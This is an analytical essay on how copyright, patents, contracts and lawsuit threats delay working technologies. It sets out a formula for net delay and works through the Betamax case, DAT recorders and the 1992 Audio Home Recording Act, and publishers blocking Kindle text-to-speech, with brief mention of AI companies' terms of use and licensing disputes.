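# How Long Contracts and Licences Delay a Working Technology

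## What counts as a delay and how to measure one

How long can a record label, publisher or software company use a copyright, patent, contract or the threat of a lawsuit to keep a working product from buyers? Makers of music recorders, e-readers and streaming services have faced these restrictions. AI companies now face them when they collect training material, send their software onto other firms' websites or buy access to a competitor's model.

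A private restriction limits the use of a technology through someone's rights, contract terms or threat to sue. Whoever imposes it can drop it at any time, usually for a price, whereas a government ban rests on public law and only the state can lift it. An incumbent is often behind a private restriction, meaning a firm or group whose income or position the new technology threatens. A rightsholder owns the copyright, patent or other right that a user needs permission for. A record label facing a new way to copy music is both an incumbent and a rightsholder. A trade union usually owns no copyright in its members' work, so it has to bargain for limits in a contract.

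### The tools and whom they bind

Copyright gives its owner control over copying a text, recording or program, and a patent gives its owner control over making, using or selling an invention. Both bind everyone in the country that grants them, including people who have never dealt with the owner. A patent binds even someone who invented the same thing independently. Copyright does not cover facts, and American law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use".

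A contract binds only the people who made it. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, the standard American example, ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which the court assumed copyright did not protect. It sold the database on disc to the public for about $150 under a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a set in a shop in Madison, Wisconsin, and resold the listings online. The appeals court enforced the licence because the software had displayed it on screen and Zeidenberg had carried on regardless. But the judge, Easterbrook (1996), pointed out that a copyright is "a right against the world", whereas under a contract "strangers may do as they please". Someone who found the discs in the street would not be bound by the licence, although copyright would still limit copying of the search program that came with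 them.

Terms of service are the conditions a company sets for using its website, app or programming interface (which lets other software use the service). They bind users who accept them, and many lawsuits are about who has accepted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Bright Data, a company that gathers and sells data from websites. Judge Edward Chen ruled for Bright Data in January 2024 because Meta could not show that Bright Data had collected anything while logged in. According to Courthouse News, Chen reasoned that a visitor without an account never sees the terms and so is not a "user" bound by them.

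Having an account may not bind a user to the terms either. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to hold a user of the chatbot Grok to the terms of its maker, xAI. The sign-up page showed them in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, well away from the buttons. The disputed clause only fixed which court would hear lawsuits, but a limit on use has to pass the same test of notice. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026) quotes a lawyer's view that a mandatory checkbox would have avoided the argument, so a careful company can easily fix this weakness.

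Terms can be unenforceable even when users tick a box to accept them. X, the social network, also sued Bright Data, and a court dismissed those claims in 2024, ruling that federal copyright law overrode them. The law firm Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* explains that X's users own what they post and X holds only a nonexclusive licence to it. Easterbrook had let ProCD restrict by contract what copyright left open, but the X ruling shows that courts will not always allow this.

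AI suppliers' terms include an acceptable-use policy, which forbids certain uses of their models. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can enforce the policy by closing accounts, as OpenAI did to the developer of a bot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The maker of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has no account to close and must find the misuse and go to court. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), no model maker was then known to have sued over such terms, and copyright probably does not protect the parameters. Meta sent takedown notices when its Llama model first spread without permission, then gave up as the copies multiplied.

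Many products need permission from a large number of rightsholders. A holdout is a rightsholder who refuses after others have agreed, and a single one can leave a catalogue incomplete or block a launch. Under a statutory licence, the law grants permission for a set fee, so rightsholders cannot refuse.

### What a breach can cost

An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, can block a product directly. Section 502 of the U.S. Code's copyright title lets courts grant temporary and final injunctions against infringement, which apply nationwide. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is still going on, so it can take a product off the market long before the court decides whether the product was lawful.

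Damages work more through fear, and American copyright law increases that fear by setting damages for each work separately. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504, an owner can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and the court can raise the award to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. A company deciding whether to launch cannot know where in that two-hundredfold range a court would land.

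In July 2026 a judge approved the largest settlement so far, Anthropic's payment of $1.5 billion to authors and publishers, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Minimum statutory damages for that many books would be roughly $360 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement would be about $72 billion. The payment covered books that Anthropic had taken from pirate websites. A different judge, William Alsup, had found in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was not itself illegal, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026).

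Someone who breaks a contract ordinarily owes the other side for its losses, not a fixed sum per work. Cutting off supply is a quicker penalty and needs no court. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool while testing GPT-5, in breach of the terms. OpenAI replied that such access was for ordinary benchmarking and safety work.

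### The formula

A technology is deployable once it works well enough for people to buy or use it, and the proof is actual sale or use somewhere. A laboratory demonstration does not count, since starting the clock there would charge the rightsholder with years that engineers spent on finishing the product. The gross gap is the time between that date and the day the technology becomes available in the restricted market. Net delay is what remains after subtracting the wait that would have occurred without the restriction:

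net delay = (date available under the restriction − date deployable) − lag expected anyway

If a hypothetical device goes on sale abroad in January 2010 and reaches the restricted market in July 2013, the gross gap is 42 months. If the maker would have needed 12 months anyway to find distributors and adapt the product, the net delay is 30 months. The two launch dates are usually easy to find, but the 12 months is an estimate. If it could plausibly be from 6 to 24 months, the net delay is between 18 and 36 months.

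Researchers who study Japan's late drug approvals face the same problem, but with a regulator instead of a rightsholder. *Approval lag and loss for biologic-device combination products* describes how they split the gap with the United States into "development delay", when the manufacturer files late, and "review delay", when the authority takes longer to decide. The total gap in a private dispute needs to be divided in the same way, because some of the time belongs to the maker's own preparations and only the rest to the objector.

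### Finding the lag to expect

There are three common comparators for estimating when a technology would have arrived without a restriction. One is another country where the restriction did not apply. Spotify launched in the United States after it launched in Europe, but the record labels may not have caused the whole gap, because companies rarely open everywhere at once. Countries also take up technologies at very different speeds, partly because of differences in skills, finance and regulation. Vietnam did not reach the 1980 American level of personal computers per head until 1994.

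Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) followed 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that adoption came on average 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and puts the lag at about 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 for those from after 2000. Neither study's figures can go straight into the formula, because both measure the lag from invention, often long before anything is deployable. The estimates do show that using a lag from another decade or a poorer country can give a badly wrong result. And if rightsholders were also obstructing the technology in the comparison country, its lag already includes some of the delay, so subtracting it removes too much.

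A delay can also be measured against a similar product or title that escaped the restriction. Rightsholders could switch off the Kindle's read-aloud voice book by book, so blocked and unblocked books can be compared on the same device. But rightsholders choose which books to block, and they are likely to choose the ones that earn most. Whole products are harder to match. Digital audio tape could be compared with the compact disc, but buyers might have been less interested in tape even if nobody had threatened its makers.

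The remaining option is to compare the delayed firm with another that went ahead, either with a licence or despite the threat. That firm may have had less to lose, or better lawyers. It may also have slowed down because of what happened to its rival. Michael Carrier's *Copyright and Innovation: The Untold Story* (2012) drew on interviews with 31 senior people from technology companies, record companies and venture capital, and traced how innovators and investors reacted to the injunction against the file-sharing service Napster. If investors withdrew from digital music generally, the other firms in the field were affected too, and comparing against them understates the delay.

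Steven Marks of the Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade body, disputes that innovation suffered. In *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth*, he points to vigorous licensing after Napster and contrasts the decade's new services with the static choices of the previous half century. This comparison is flawed because the internet arrived between the two periods. Consumers could have had far more choice than in 1980 and still less than they would have had without the lawsuits.

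### Coverage

Restrictions seldom block a technology completely. Coverage is the share of titles, users or uses for which it is available. Multiplying the blocked share (one minus coverage) by the length of the restriction gives the equivalent time under a total blockage. For example, if publishers withheld 40% of titles from a new reading service for three years, the loss would equal 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 years of total blockage. If the blocked share instead fell from 40% in the first year to 20% in the second and 10% in the third, the loss would equal 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 years.

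The measured delay depends heavily on the unit. Suppose 40% of titles are withheld for three years, and those titles account for 70% of what people read. The delay is 1.2 years measured by titles and 2.1 years measured by reading. The calculation also gives every percentage point equal weight, which may be wrong. A music service that lacks two-fifths of all songs might attract no subscribers, while a voice feature that works on three-fifths of books is still useful to a blind reader.

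### Stopped, postponed or altered

A restriction can stop a technology for good, postpone it, or let it through in altered form. The formula works only for postponed technologies, because a stopped one has no release date. Leaving out the stopped ones distorts the average. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* (Yamada, Sato and Hirakawa, 2026) compares children's cancer drugs approved in the United States before 2017 with those approved later. Among the drugs that Japan also approved for children, the median wait after American approval fell from 48.9 months to 21.1 months, which on its own would suggest a great improvement. But the share of drugs approved in Japan at all fell from 81.8% (9 of 11) to 31.8% (21 of 66).

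The earlier group is small, and some of the missing drugs may still arrive, since ten were in development in Japan when the study closed. For any restriction still in force, one can record only a minimum delay, the time elapsed so far, and it may not be clear for years whether "stopped" is the right word.

An altered release is easy to miss because the product appears to be back. In January 2024 Apple disabled blood-oxygen readings on watches it sold in the United States, after the medical-device maker Masimo won an import ban from a trade agency over its patents. Although an agency issued the ban, it rested on Masimo's private right. Fierce Biotech's *Apple brings back blood oxygen tracking to Apple Watch* reported that the feature returned after 18 months in a redesigned version. The American watch now collected only the raw data, and the iPhone calculated and displayed the result, while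 watches sold abroad could display it on the wrist. An appeals court upheld the original ban in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Patent Rulings Reflect Force, Failings of Import Ban* (2026), by which time American customers had been using the workaround for months. The trade agency closed the matter on 17 April 2026, as Tom's Guide noted in *The Apple Watch blood oxygen ban is over* (2026).

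Apple was already selling the feature in the United States, so the expected lag is zero and no comparator is needed. The delay still has two possible lengths, because buyers of the affected watches went 18 months without any reading and at least 27 months without one on the watch itself.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

Long, public and expensive disputes become famous, while most others leave little trace. For *The Patent Enforcement Iceberg*, Lemley, Richardson and Oliver (2019) asked 68 companies how many patent demands they had received in one year. The 30 that replied reported 593 demands, of which 413, or 70%, ended without a lawsuit. The researchers had expected a higher share, since earlier guesses ran as high as 90%. Most respondents were large technology firms the researchers already knew, so the share may not hold elsewhere. The survey did not ask how the demands turned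 out, because an answer might have breached a confidential settlement, so we can't tell from it how many of the 413 ended in a payment, a dropped claim or a postponed product. Many were probably settled quickly, and leaving out quick settlements makes the typical private restriction look longer than it is.

Products that nobody attempted bias the record in the opposite direction. A founder who reads about another company's lawsuit and chooses a different business leaves no court file or launch date. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog survey of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, argues that historians undercount restraint because unbuilt technologies tend to survive only as obscure footnotes. One of its examples is the mechanised sawmill, which the English left alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed it. The supposed obstacle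 there was a public ban, but an exaggerated fear of a copyright or patent suit could have the same effect. The two biases do not cancel out, because they affect different estimates. Missing settlements make the average dispute look longer, and missing products make private restrictions seem to prevent less in total than they do.

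## Home taping: holding back recorders by threatening to sue

A company needs no permission from a film studio or record label to make tape recorders. It copies no films or songs itself and has signed no licence, so the rightsholder has no contract to enforce. The rightsholder can still sue by arguing that the maker is responsible for the copying its customers do at home, a claim American lawyers call contributory infringement. One such suit can ask a court to stop all sales of the product. Suing individual customers is impractical, as music publishers conceded when they sued Sony in 1990, according to *Digital Audio Recording Technology and American Copyright Law* (Weimer 1992), a legal report for Congress.

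Rightsholders used this argument against two recorders. Sony's Betamax video recorder stayed on sale through a lawsuit that lasted about seven years, but digital audio tape (DAT) recorders stayed out of ordinary American shops for about three years before anyone sued.

### The Betamax stayed on sale

Sony launched the Betamax in 1975, and Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued the following year. They complained that Sony was selling the machines so that viewers could record the studios' broadcasts, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*. Sony won the trial in 1979 and lost the appeal in 1981, but the appeals court left the penalty for later and did not order the Betamax off the market, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications. The Supreme Court heard arguments in January and October 1983 and ruled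 for Sony on 17 January 1984 (*Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios*, 1984).

The Court's two main reasons were that some owners of television programmes did not mind viewers taping a broadcast to watch later, and that Universal had not shown this "time-shifting" was likely to do more than minimal harm. The recorder therefore had substantial lawful uses, and selling it did not make Sony liable for the unlawful ones.

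Americans could buy a video recorder throughout those years, so the suit caused no gross gap. It could have slowed sales by frightening shops or buyers, but the figures show little sign of that. About one American household in 100 had a video recorder in 1980, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*. Sales to dealers then doubled, from about 2.0 million machines in 1982 to an estimated 4.1 million in 1983, while the appeals court's ruling against Sony still stood. If legal doubt had been holding buyers back, sales should have jumped after January 1984, but the fastest growth came before then. The Los Angeles Times (1986) put ownership at about 30% of homes at the end of 1985, and by 1988 it was nearly 60%. Some early drag is possible, since the suit was already four years old when ownership stood at 1%.

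The studios had few ways to hold back home recorders besides the lawsuit. Sony was already selling recorders when the studios sued, and RCA, General Electric and Magnavox joined the market with machines made by Matsushita and Hitachi. The studios also could not cut off the supply of programmes to record, because viewers taped free broadcasts.

The ruling covered only home recording of free broadcasts for later viewing. It did not deal with audio taping, cable television or tape libraries, so record companies could still argue that a music recorder was different.

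### A threat aimed at whoever went first

DAT machines could record and play sound of compact-disc quality on a cassette smaller than the ordinary kind. Copies made on analog cassettes get worse with each generation, but a digital copy of a digital copy can be practically indistinguishable from the original. Manufacturers showed DAT machines at a Japanese audio show in October 1986 and were selling them in Japan and Europe by early 1987.

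The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced in 1987 that it would sue the first company to sell a consumer DAT recorder in the United States. Many observers held this threat largely responsible for the machines' absence from the American mass market, according to *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Each manufacturer had a reason to let another go first, because the first would have to pay for the lawsuit and might lose it. If it won, its competitors could sell freely without having spent anything on lawyers.

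Marantz, a California hi-fi company that bought its machines from Japanese factories, was willing to be first. It announced an American launch in June 1987 but could not find a Japanese manufacturer to build the recorder, and shelved the plan that autumn. It tried again in March 1988 and failed for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital Machine May Be Obsolete by Time It Arrives* reported that Harman Kardon and Casio had similar experiences. The RIAA's threat to sue stopped Marantz by deterring its suppliers, who had more to lose.

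The threat of a lawsuit worked even though the case looked weak. In January 1988 Ralph Oman, the head of the Copyright Office, said that DAT recorders had many legitimate uses and that he did not expect courts to find them infringing. But manufacturers were also watching Congress, where record companies were lobbying for a law that could make early machines illegal to sell. The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital audio tape machines will soon be sold in US* attributed the delay more to this prospect than to existing copyright law. Casio's president said most manufacturers were waiting to learn what anti-copying chip Congress might require.

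### The copy-code test

The record companies' preferred chip came from CBS Records. Record companies would use an encoder to remove a narrow band around 3,840 hertz, within the range of ordinary music. A decoder inside the DAT recorder would compare that band with the frequencies just above and below it, and would stop the recording if it found the gap, called a "notch". In 1987 Representative Henry Waxman introduced a bill that would have required, for one year, the decoder in every DAT recorder sold in the United States. Waxman (1990), in *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act of 1990*, said the main provisions were included in a large trade bill, but House members removed them for procedural reasons before the vote.

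Both industries demonstrated the system at a congressional hearing. DeConcini (1990) recalled in *Digital Audio Tape Recorder Act* that the music sounded fine when the record companies ran the demonstration and plainly damaged when the electronics makers did. The committees asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, to find out who was right.

Bell, Stenbakken and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluation of A Copy Prevention Method for Digital Audio Tape Systems*, reported that the system failed in every respect. For about half the tracks they studied, the recorder sometimes copied music that the encoder had notched. It also wrongly refused to record 16 of 502 unnotched tracks. In a listening test, 15 experienced listeners switched between the notched and original versions of ten pieces. For two of the pieces, 12 of the 15 identified the notched version, a score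 that guessing would produce less than 2% of the time. The engineers also built circuits that defeated the system in five different ways, for around $100.

The RIAA quickly dropped the copy code but, according to Stereophile's *DAT*, warned that anyone who tried to bring a DAT recorder to market would still face a lawsuit.

### Withholding the music

Record companies could also hold back DAT whatever the courts decided about home taping, because they owned most of the albums that people could play on it. They refused to license their recordings for sale on DAT cassettes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Compromise Reached on Digital Audio Tapes* reported in 1989 that this had effectively stopped the format from catching on in the United States. A few prerecorded tapes were sold, mainly classical and jazz, at $25 or more.

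Winning a lawsuit would not have helped a manufacturer here, because copyright owners are generally free to refuse a licence. Oman's opinion that DAT recorders were lawful did not affect their freedom to refuse.

The record companies had also influenced the recorder's design. According to Mitchell's *Is DAT Doomed?*, designers originally gave DAT about the same sampling rate (the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound) as the compact disc. Manufacturers reluctantly raised the rate on consumer models so that the machines could not make a direct digital copy of a CD. Owners had to copy through the analog connection instead, and Japanese buyers regarded the recorder as crippled.

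### From Athens to the 1992 Act

In June 1989 record-industry representatives and 15 Japanese and European electronics companies signed an agreement in Athens to ask governments to require a Serial Copy Management System in every consumer DAT recorder. The system allowed copies of an original but not copies of copies. Digital recordings already carried codes that identified the type of source and whether the recording was under copyright. When a recorder copied a protected CD digitally, it wrote a new code onto the tape, and other DAT recorders would not record from a tape with that code. Recorders could not identify copyrighted music that came through an analog connection, so they allowed one extra generation of copies from those sources.

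A user could still make any number of tapes from the same CD. Bob Buziak, the president of RCA Records, asked what would stop someone from connecting ten recorders to one CD player. He answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether RCA would now license its music for DAT.

The Athens agreement also contained no royalty and was only a joint request for legislation. Members of Congress introduced bills in February and March 1990, and in late June Sony began an American sales campaign with recorders that already contained the copy limit. On 9 July the songwriter Sammy Cahn and four music publishers filed a class action against Sony, asking the court to ban sales of the recorders and blank tapes. Songwriters and publishers earn a separate royalty on each recording sold, and the agreement gave them nothing for home copies.

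The publishers held out. They argued that Sony's decision to fit the copy limit, which the manufacturers had offered as a concession, proved that it knew customers would copy protected music. Sony called the suit baseless and kept selling recorders, but Congress stopped work on the legislation.

A year later the two sides settled, and on 11 July 1991 they announced that they would support a law with a royalty as well as the copy limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Digital Electronics Makers Will Pay Royalties* gave the terms. Manufacturers would pay 2% of the wholesale price of each digital recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, and 3% of the wholesale price of blank tapes and discs. Publishers and songwriters would receive one-third of the money. The record companies would receive two-thirds and pass part of it to performers and their unions. In return, the publishers dropped the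 suit and the rightsholders accepted that home taping for personal use was legal.

Some European countries, including Austria, France, Finland and West Germany, already collected a royalty on blank tapes, and West Germany also collected one on recorders. The blank-tape royalties raised modest sums in 1987, about $3.2 million in Finland and $15.3 million in West Germany.

Congress passed the compromise as the Audio Home Recording Act before it adjourned on 9 October 1992. *Copyright Legislation in the 102d Congress* (1992) notes that the Act began as a 57-page bill with a technical document of more than 30 pages attached. The Act barred infringement suits over the recorders and blank media it covered, and over consumers' noncommercial use of them to copy music.

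### How long the delay lasted

DAT was deployable by early 1987, when people in Japan and Europe could buy it. Sony's June 1990 campaign is the best date for its arrival in the United States, which makes the gross gap about 40 months. A few machines arrived earlier, but none of these amounted to a consumer launch. Professional models costing $2,500 to $7,000 were on sale from 1987, and the RIAA did not object. Unofficial importers sold small numbers of consumer recorders. In April 1989 Nakamichi began importing a $10,000 recorder and expected to sell about 500 in a year. The Congressional Research Service (1990) identified the company as defying the threats.

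The delay caused by the threat of a lawsuit depends on when manufacturers would otherwise have launched DAT recorders. Marantz planned to sell them in 1987, and the compact disc had reached America in 1983, a year after its launch in Japan. But electronics executives gave other reasons for waiting. Some Japanese companies worried about trade friction with the United States, and some feared that DAT would hurt sales of their CD players, which fewer than 10% of American households had bought.

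| When DAT would have reached America without the threat | Expected lag | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1987, as Marantz planned | 6 months | 34 months |
| A year after Japan, like the compact disc | 12 months | 28 months |
| Late 1988, after manufacturers had sold more CD players | 20 months | 20 months |

The Associated Press described the American launch as nearly three years later than first expected (*Oh, DAT Music Dream at Last*, Roanoke Times, 1990), which supports the top of this range. The 20-month figure assumes that manufacturers had strong reasons of their own to wait, but Marantz's two attempts to launch are evidence against this. The most reasonable estimate is a net delay of two to three years.

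The delay may have harmed consumers much less than its length suggests, because few people bought DAT recorders even where nobody was threatening to sue. By July 1989 manufacturers had sold only about 60,000 worldwide, most of them in Japan. Forecasters in 1987 had expected 220,000 American sales in 1988 alone, assuming the price would fall from about $1,500 to $250 within a few years. Technics still planned to charge $1,200 to $1,300 in 1990, when a CD player cost less than $200. Mitchell thought DAT was too expensive to replace the ordinary cassette, whatever Congress did.

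Japan is a flawed comparison, however, because the record companies influenced the market there too. Japanese recorders could not copy CDs digitally, and one American record executive boasted that DAT had not sold well anywhere because the industry had "banded together and said no". Price still looks like the bigger obstacle. In April 1992, nine months after the settlement, a large electronics chain near Washington was selling a Sony recorder for $599, but only by special order. By then Philips and Sony were preparing two newer formats, the Digital Compact Cassette and the MiniDisc, so DAT had also lost any chance that an earlier start might have given it.

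The dispute over home taping also hurt other products. DAT cassettes could hold computer data, but low audio sales kept production small and tapes expensive, and some makers of storage drives chose a different format. In 1988, a company that sold blank recordable CDs announced that it would not supply consumers, to limit the copyright controversy.

### Did home taping cut sales?

The record companies argued that people who could make perfect copies would stop buying albums, leaving less money for songwriters and performers and fewer recordings by new artists. They put their losses from taping at about $1.5 billion a year in 1990. Electronics makers replied that taping made people more interested in music and so helped sales, as cassette decks had complemented record players. Representative Joe Barton, who sided with them, said nobody had shown that DAT had led to commercial piracy in Japan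 or Europe.

Each industry paid for research that supported its position. Warner Communications' *Home Taping* (1982), a mail survey by a company that owned record labels, reported that 40% of respondents would have bought the last album they taped if taping had been impossible. People often misjudge what they would have done, and respondents could say they would have bought an album without having to pay for it. The company that ran the government's survey said in the Quirk's article *Music enthusiast or lawbreaker?* that earlier studies had tended to confirm their sponsors' positions.

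That government survey questioned about 1,500 people aged ten and over in autumn 1988. Four in ten had taped music in the previous year, compared with 21% to 22% ten years earlier. Americans taped individual pieces of music more than a billion times a year. Most people who copied a record, tape or disc had copied one they owned, often to play in the car. Tapers also bought more recorded music than non-tapers, but this does not prove that taping increased sales, because keen listeners would probably do more of both.

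Survey respondents who owned machines with two cassette slots or high-speed copying had about as many homemade tapes as other people, which suggests that better equipment did not cause much extra taping. Few people made copies from homemade tapes, so the serial copy limit on DAT recorders blocked something consumers rarely did. The record companies could reply that people rarely copied copies because analog ones sounded poor, and that digital ones would not. The survey could not test this.

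The Office of Technology Assessment hired three economists to analyse the data. William Johnson found no statistically significant rate at which copies replaced purchases. Fred Mannering modelled a complete ban on home taping under 24 sets of assumptions, and his estimates of the change in record-company revenue varied by a factor of 30. In every case consumers lost more than the record companies gained, and society's net loss was in the billions of dollars. The model covered only the short term, and the agency thought the long-term effect could go either way. The evidence did not establish how much taping hurt sales, but it gave little support for keeping the recorders off the market.

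### The computer outside the Act

The 1992 Act applied to machines whose recording function was primarily for making private digital copies of music. Waxman's 1990 bill had used a similar test for tape recorders, to exclude equipment that people used mainly for something else. Personal computers and their hard drives were exempt because computers had many other uses, so computer makers did not have to pay the royalty or install the copy limit.

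The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1989 that the boundary between music equipment and computers was disappearing. It also reported a Sony executive's forecast that a music player with no moving parts might appear in about ten years. Diamond Multimedia released one in 1998, the Rio, a pocket player that stored compressed MP3 files copied from the owner's computer.

The RIAA sued that October and asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the Rio lacked the serial copy limit and that Diamond had paid no royalty. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in June 1999. The Act regulated devices that copied from music recordings such as CDs and tapes, but the Rio copied from a hard drive. The judges added that Congress had meant to protect personal uses such as making a portable copy of music one already owned. Diamond kept selling the Rio during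 the case, as Sony had done with the Betamax.

The exemption also limited the protection that consumers had gained in 1992. When Napster cited the Act in its defence, the appeals court ruled in 2001 that the Act did not cover downloads to a computer's hard drive. The royalty still applied to only a few products. Makers of blank CDs paid it on discs sold for home music recorders but not on ordinary computer discs, which could hold the same songs.

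## Kindle text-to-speech: switching off a feature title by title

Record companies kept DAT recorders out of American shops for two to three years, but Amazon's Kindle 2 e-reader reached buyers on time in February 2009. Rightsholders restricted only its text-to-speech feature, which publishers could turn off for individual books.

Text-to-speech software had been able to read e-books aloud on PCs for years, according to Benetech's *The Struggle for Book Access* (2009). Benetech runs Bookshare, an online library for people who cannot read ordinary print. Some publishers had blocked text-to-speech on PCs too, and in 2002 two accessibility campaigners were already calling the blocked titles "soundproof". The Kindle brought text-to-speech to a popular device with a shop of 230,000 books.

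### Eighteen days in February 2009

Amazon announced the $359 Kindle 2 on 9 February. It labelled the text-to-speech voice experimental but promised that it would read anything the device could display, including newspapers and the owner's own documents (Amazon, 2009). The Authors Guild, a society of about 9,000 American writers, objected the next day, and on 12 February it emailed its members to suggest that they ask Amazon to disable the feature. *Authors Want Amazon Kindle to Stop Talking* (Mottl, 2009) reported that an Amazon spokesperson called the software "clearly legal" and asked whether it was illegal to read a book aloud to yourself.

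Amazon began shipping the Kindle 2 on 23 February, according to *Kindle 2's TTS Flare-Up Quickly Extinguished* (Klie, 2009). The next day the Authors Guild's president, Roy Blount Jr., attacked the text-to-speech feature in the New York Times. On 27 February, four days after shipping began, Amazon gave in and said that rightsholders could decide title by title whether the Kindle would read their books aloud.

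### The legal argument

American copyright law gives owners separate control over copying a work, making new works based on it (derivative works) and performing it in public. The Guild argued that the voice turned an e-book into an audiobook, which publishers license separately, and that Amazon had not bought the audio rights. In its statement of 27 February, Amazon (2009) denied that the Kindle made a copy, created a derivative work or gave a performance.

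The Los Angeles Times supported Amazon in an editorial, *The Authors Guild's attack on the Kindle 2*. The newspaper argued that "audio rights" are a term from publishing contracts and do not exist in copyright law. It also argued that the Kindle's speech was not a derivative work, because it was neither original nor preserved in a permanent form. Copyright owners control only public performances, it said, so people may read aloud to themselves and their families or have a gadget do it.

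This is probably right, but no court tested it on the Kindle, because the Guild took no further action after Amazon gave in. Three years later, two University of Colorado law students who wanted more access for blind readers still thought the law was unclear. In *Reply Comment*, Choi and Fischer (2012) told the Copyright Office that speech existing only while someone listens might or might not count as "fixed", which is a condition for infringement. They believed this doubt was discouraging people from using text-to-speech.

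The Guild's second argument did not depend on copyright law. Its director, Paul Aiken, told Mottl (2009), in *Amazon Backtracks on Kindle Voice Feature*, that many large publishers' contracts did not authorise the use of e-books on a multimedia device, and that Amazon had realised it faced a "massive contractual problem". Outsiders could not check this because the contracts were private.

### Why Amazon gave way

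Amazon needed publishers' books more than it needed text-to-speech. At the Kindle 2's launch, its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, said that "great hardware is useless without vast selection", and the company advertised that it had 103 of the 110 current New York Times bestsellers and new releases. The Authors Guild targeted this dependence in an alert, reprinted in Writer Beware's *Authors Guild Alert on "Text to Speech" Function of Kindle 2*, which recommended that authors who had not yet granted e-book rights in a title not do so now.

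Authors and publishers could withhold e-books without losing much revenue. Digital sales were still below 1% of a $25 billion American book market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon lets publishers disable Kindle 2's read-aloud feature*, so e-books brought in less than $250 million a year. Audiobook sales had passed $1 billion in 2007. Record companies had used the same kind of pressure when they refused to release albums on DAT, but publishers never had to follow through by withholding their e-books.

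The Los Angeles Times' *Right to silence Kindle 2 granted* reported that Ben Sheffner, a copyright lawyer in Los Angeles, called the Guild's copyright claims "speculative at best" and attributed 95% of Amazon's decision to business relationships. That figure is one lawyer's impression, but Amazon gave up very little by retreating. It paid no royalty, admitted no wrongdoing and kept selling the device. It also owned two audiobook companies, Audible and Brilliance, so it had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the people who license audiobooks.

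### How many books went silent

Amazon controlled text-to-speech through a setting on each e-book. If the rightsholder had blocked it, the shop page read "Text-to-Speech: Not enabled" and the option on the device was greyed out. Otherwise the feature worked. The Associated Press reported on 7 April, nearly six weeks after Amazon's retreat, that text-to-speech still worked on every Kindle book.

Random House began blocking text-to-speech in mid-May. Knowledge Ecology International, an access-to-knowledge group, first counted more than 40 blocked titles, including books by Toni Morrison and Stephen King and five of the publisher's ten best-selling Kindle books. The group withdrew an early report that Amazon had disabled the feature on copies people already owned. By 20 May Random House had turned it off on all its Kindle e-books, the first publisher to do so, according to the National Federation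 of the Blind's *Reading Rights Coalition Denounces Random House* (2009). Random House told one customer that the issue involved authors' rights and royalties.

Protecting audiobook income did not explain every book on the list. Knowledge Ecology International (2009) found text-to-speech disabled on Random House editions of *The Wealth of Nations* and *The Communist Manifesto*, whose authors had been dead for more than a century. Four Random House imprints also blocked it on e-books they were giving away, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *Amazon and Bertelsmann turn off text to speech even in Kindle books*. A publisher protecting that income title by title would probably have left these books alone, so Random House seems to have applied one rule to its whole list.

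Nobody seems to have published a full count of the titles with text-to-speech blocked, or of the publishers that blocked it. The closest available figures come from Knowledge Ecology International, which searched Google for the "Not enabled" label on Amazon's site and got 343 results on 17 May 2009 and 13,500 some weeks later. Amazon sold about 270,000 Kindle books at the time, so the later figure suggests that publishers had blocked about 5% of titles. This share is rough because Google's totals are estimates and one book can have several pages.

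The blocked share was higher among well-known books. In early 2015 the American Foundation for the Blind's *Long Form Comment, Proposed Class 9* reported a survey of 50 years of prize-winning novels. On the Kindle, 28% of the Pulitzer winners and 33% of the Hugo winners (science fiction and fantasy) were inaccessible to blind readers. The survey's sponsors were campaigning for an exemption from copy-protection law, and old prize-winners are not typical of what people buy.

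The British figure is lower. The Royal National Institute of Blind People found that 45% of that year's 1,000 most popular titles had an accessible e-book edition in 2010, and 84% in 2012 (*E-books much more accessible for blind*, Beattie's Book Blog, 2013). The other 16% in 2012 includes books with no e-book at all, so publishers' blocks can have affected at most 16% of the list. Much of the rise came from publishers issuing more e-books on more devices.

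### Readers who could not use print

For most buyers text-to-speech was a convenience, but some had no other way to read a Kindle book. The National Federation of the Blind (2009) responded to the Guild on 12 February, the same day the Guild emailed its members. In March the Federation founded the Reading Rights Coalition, which grew to 32 organisations for people with blindness, dyslexia, spinal injuries and other conditions that make print hard to use. The coalition estimated that 15 million Americans had such conditions.

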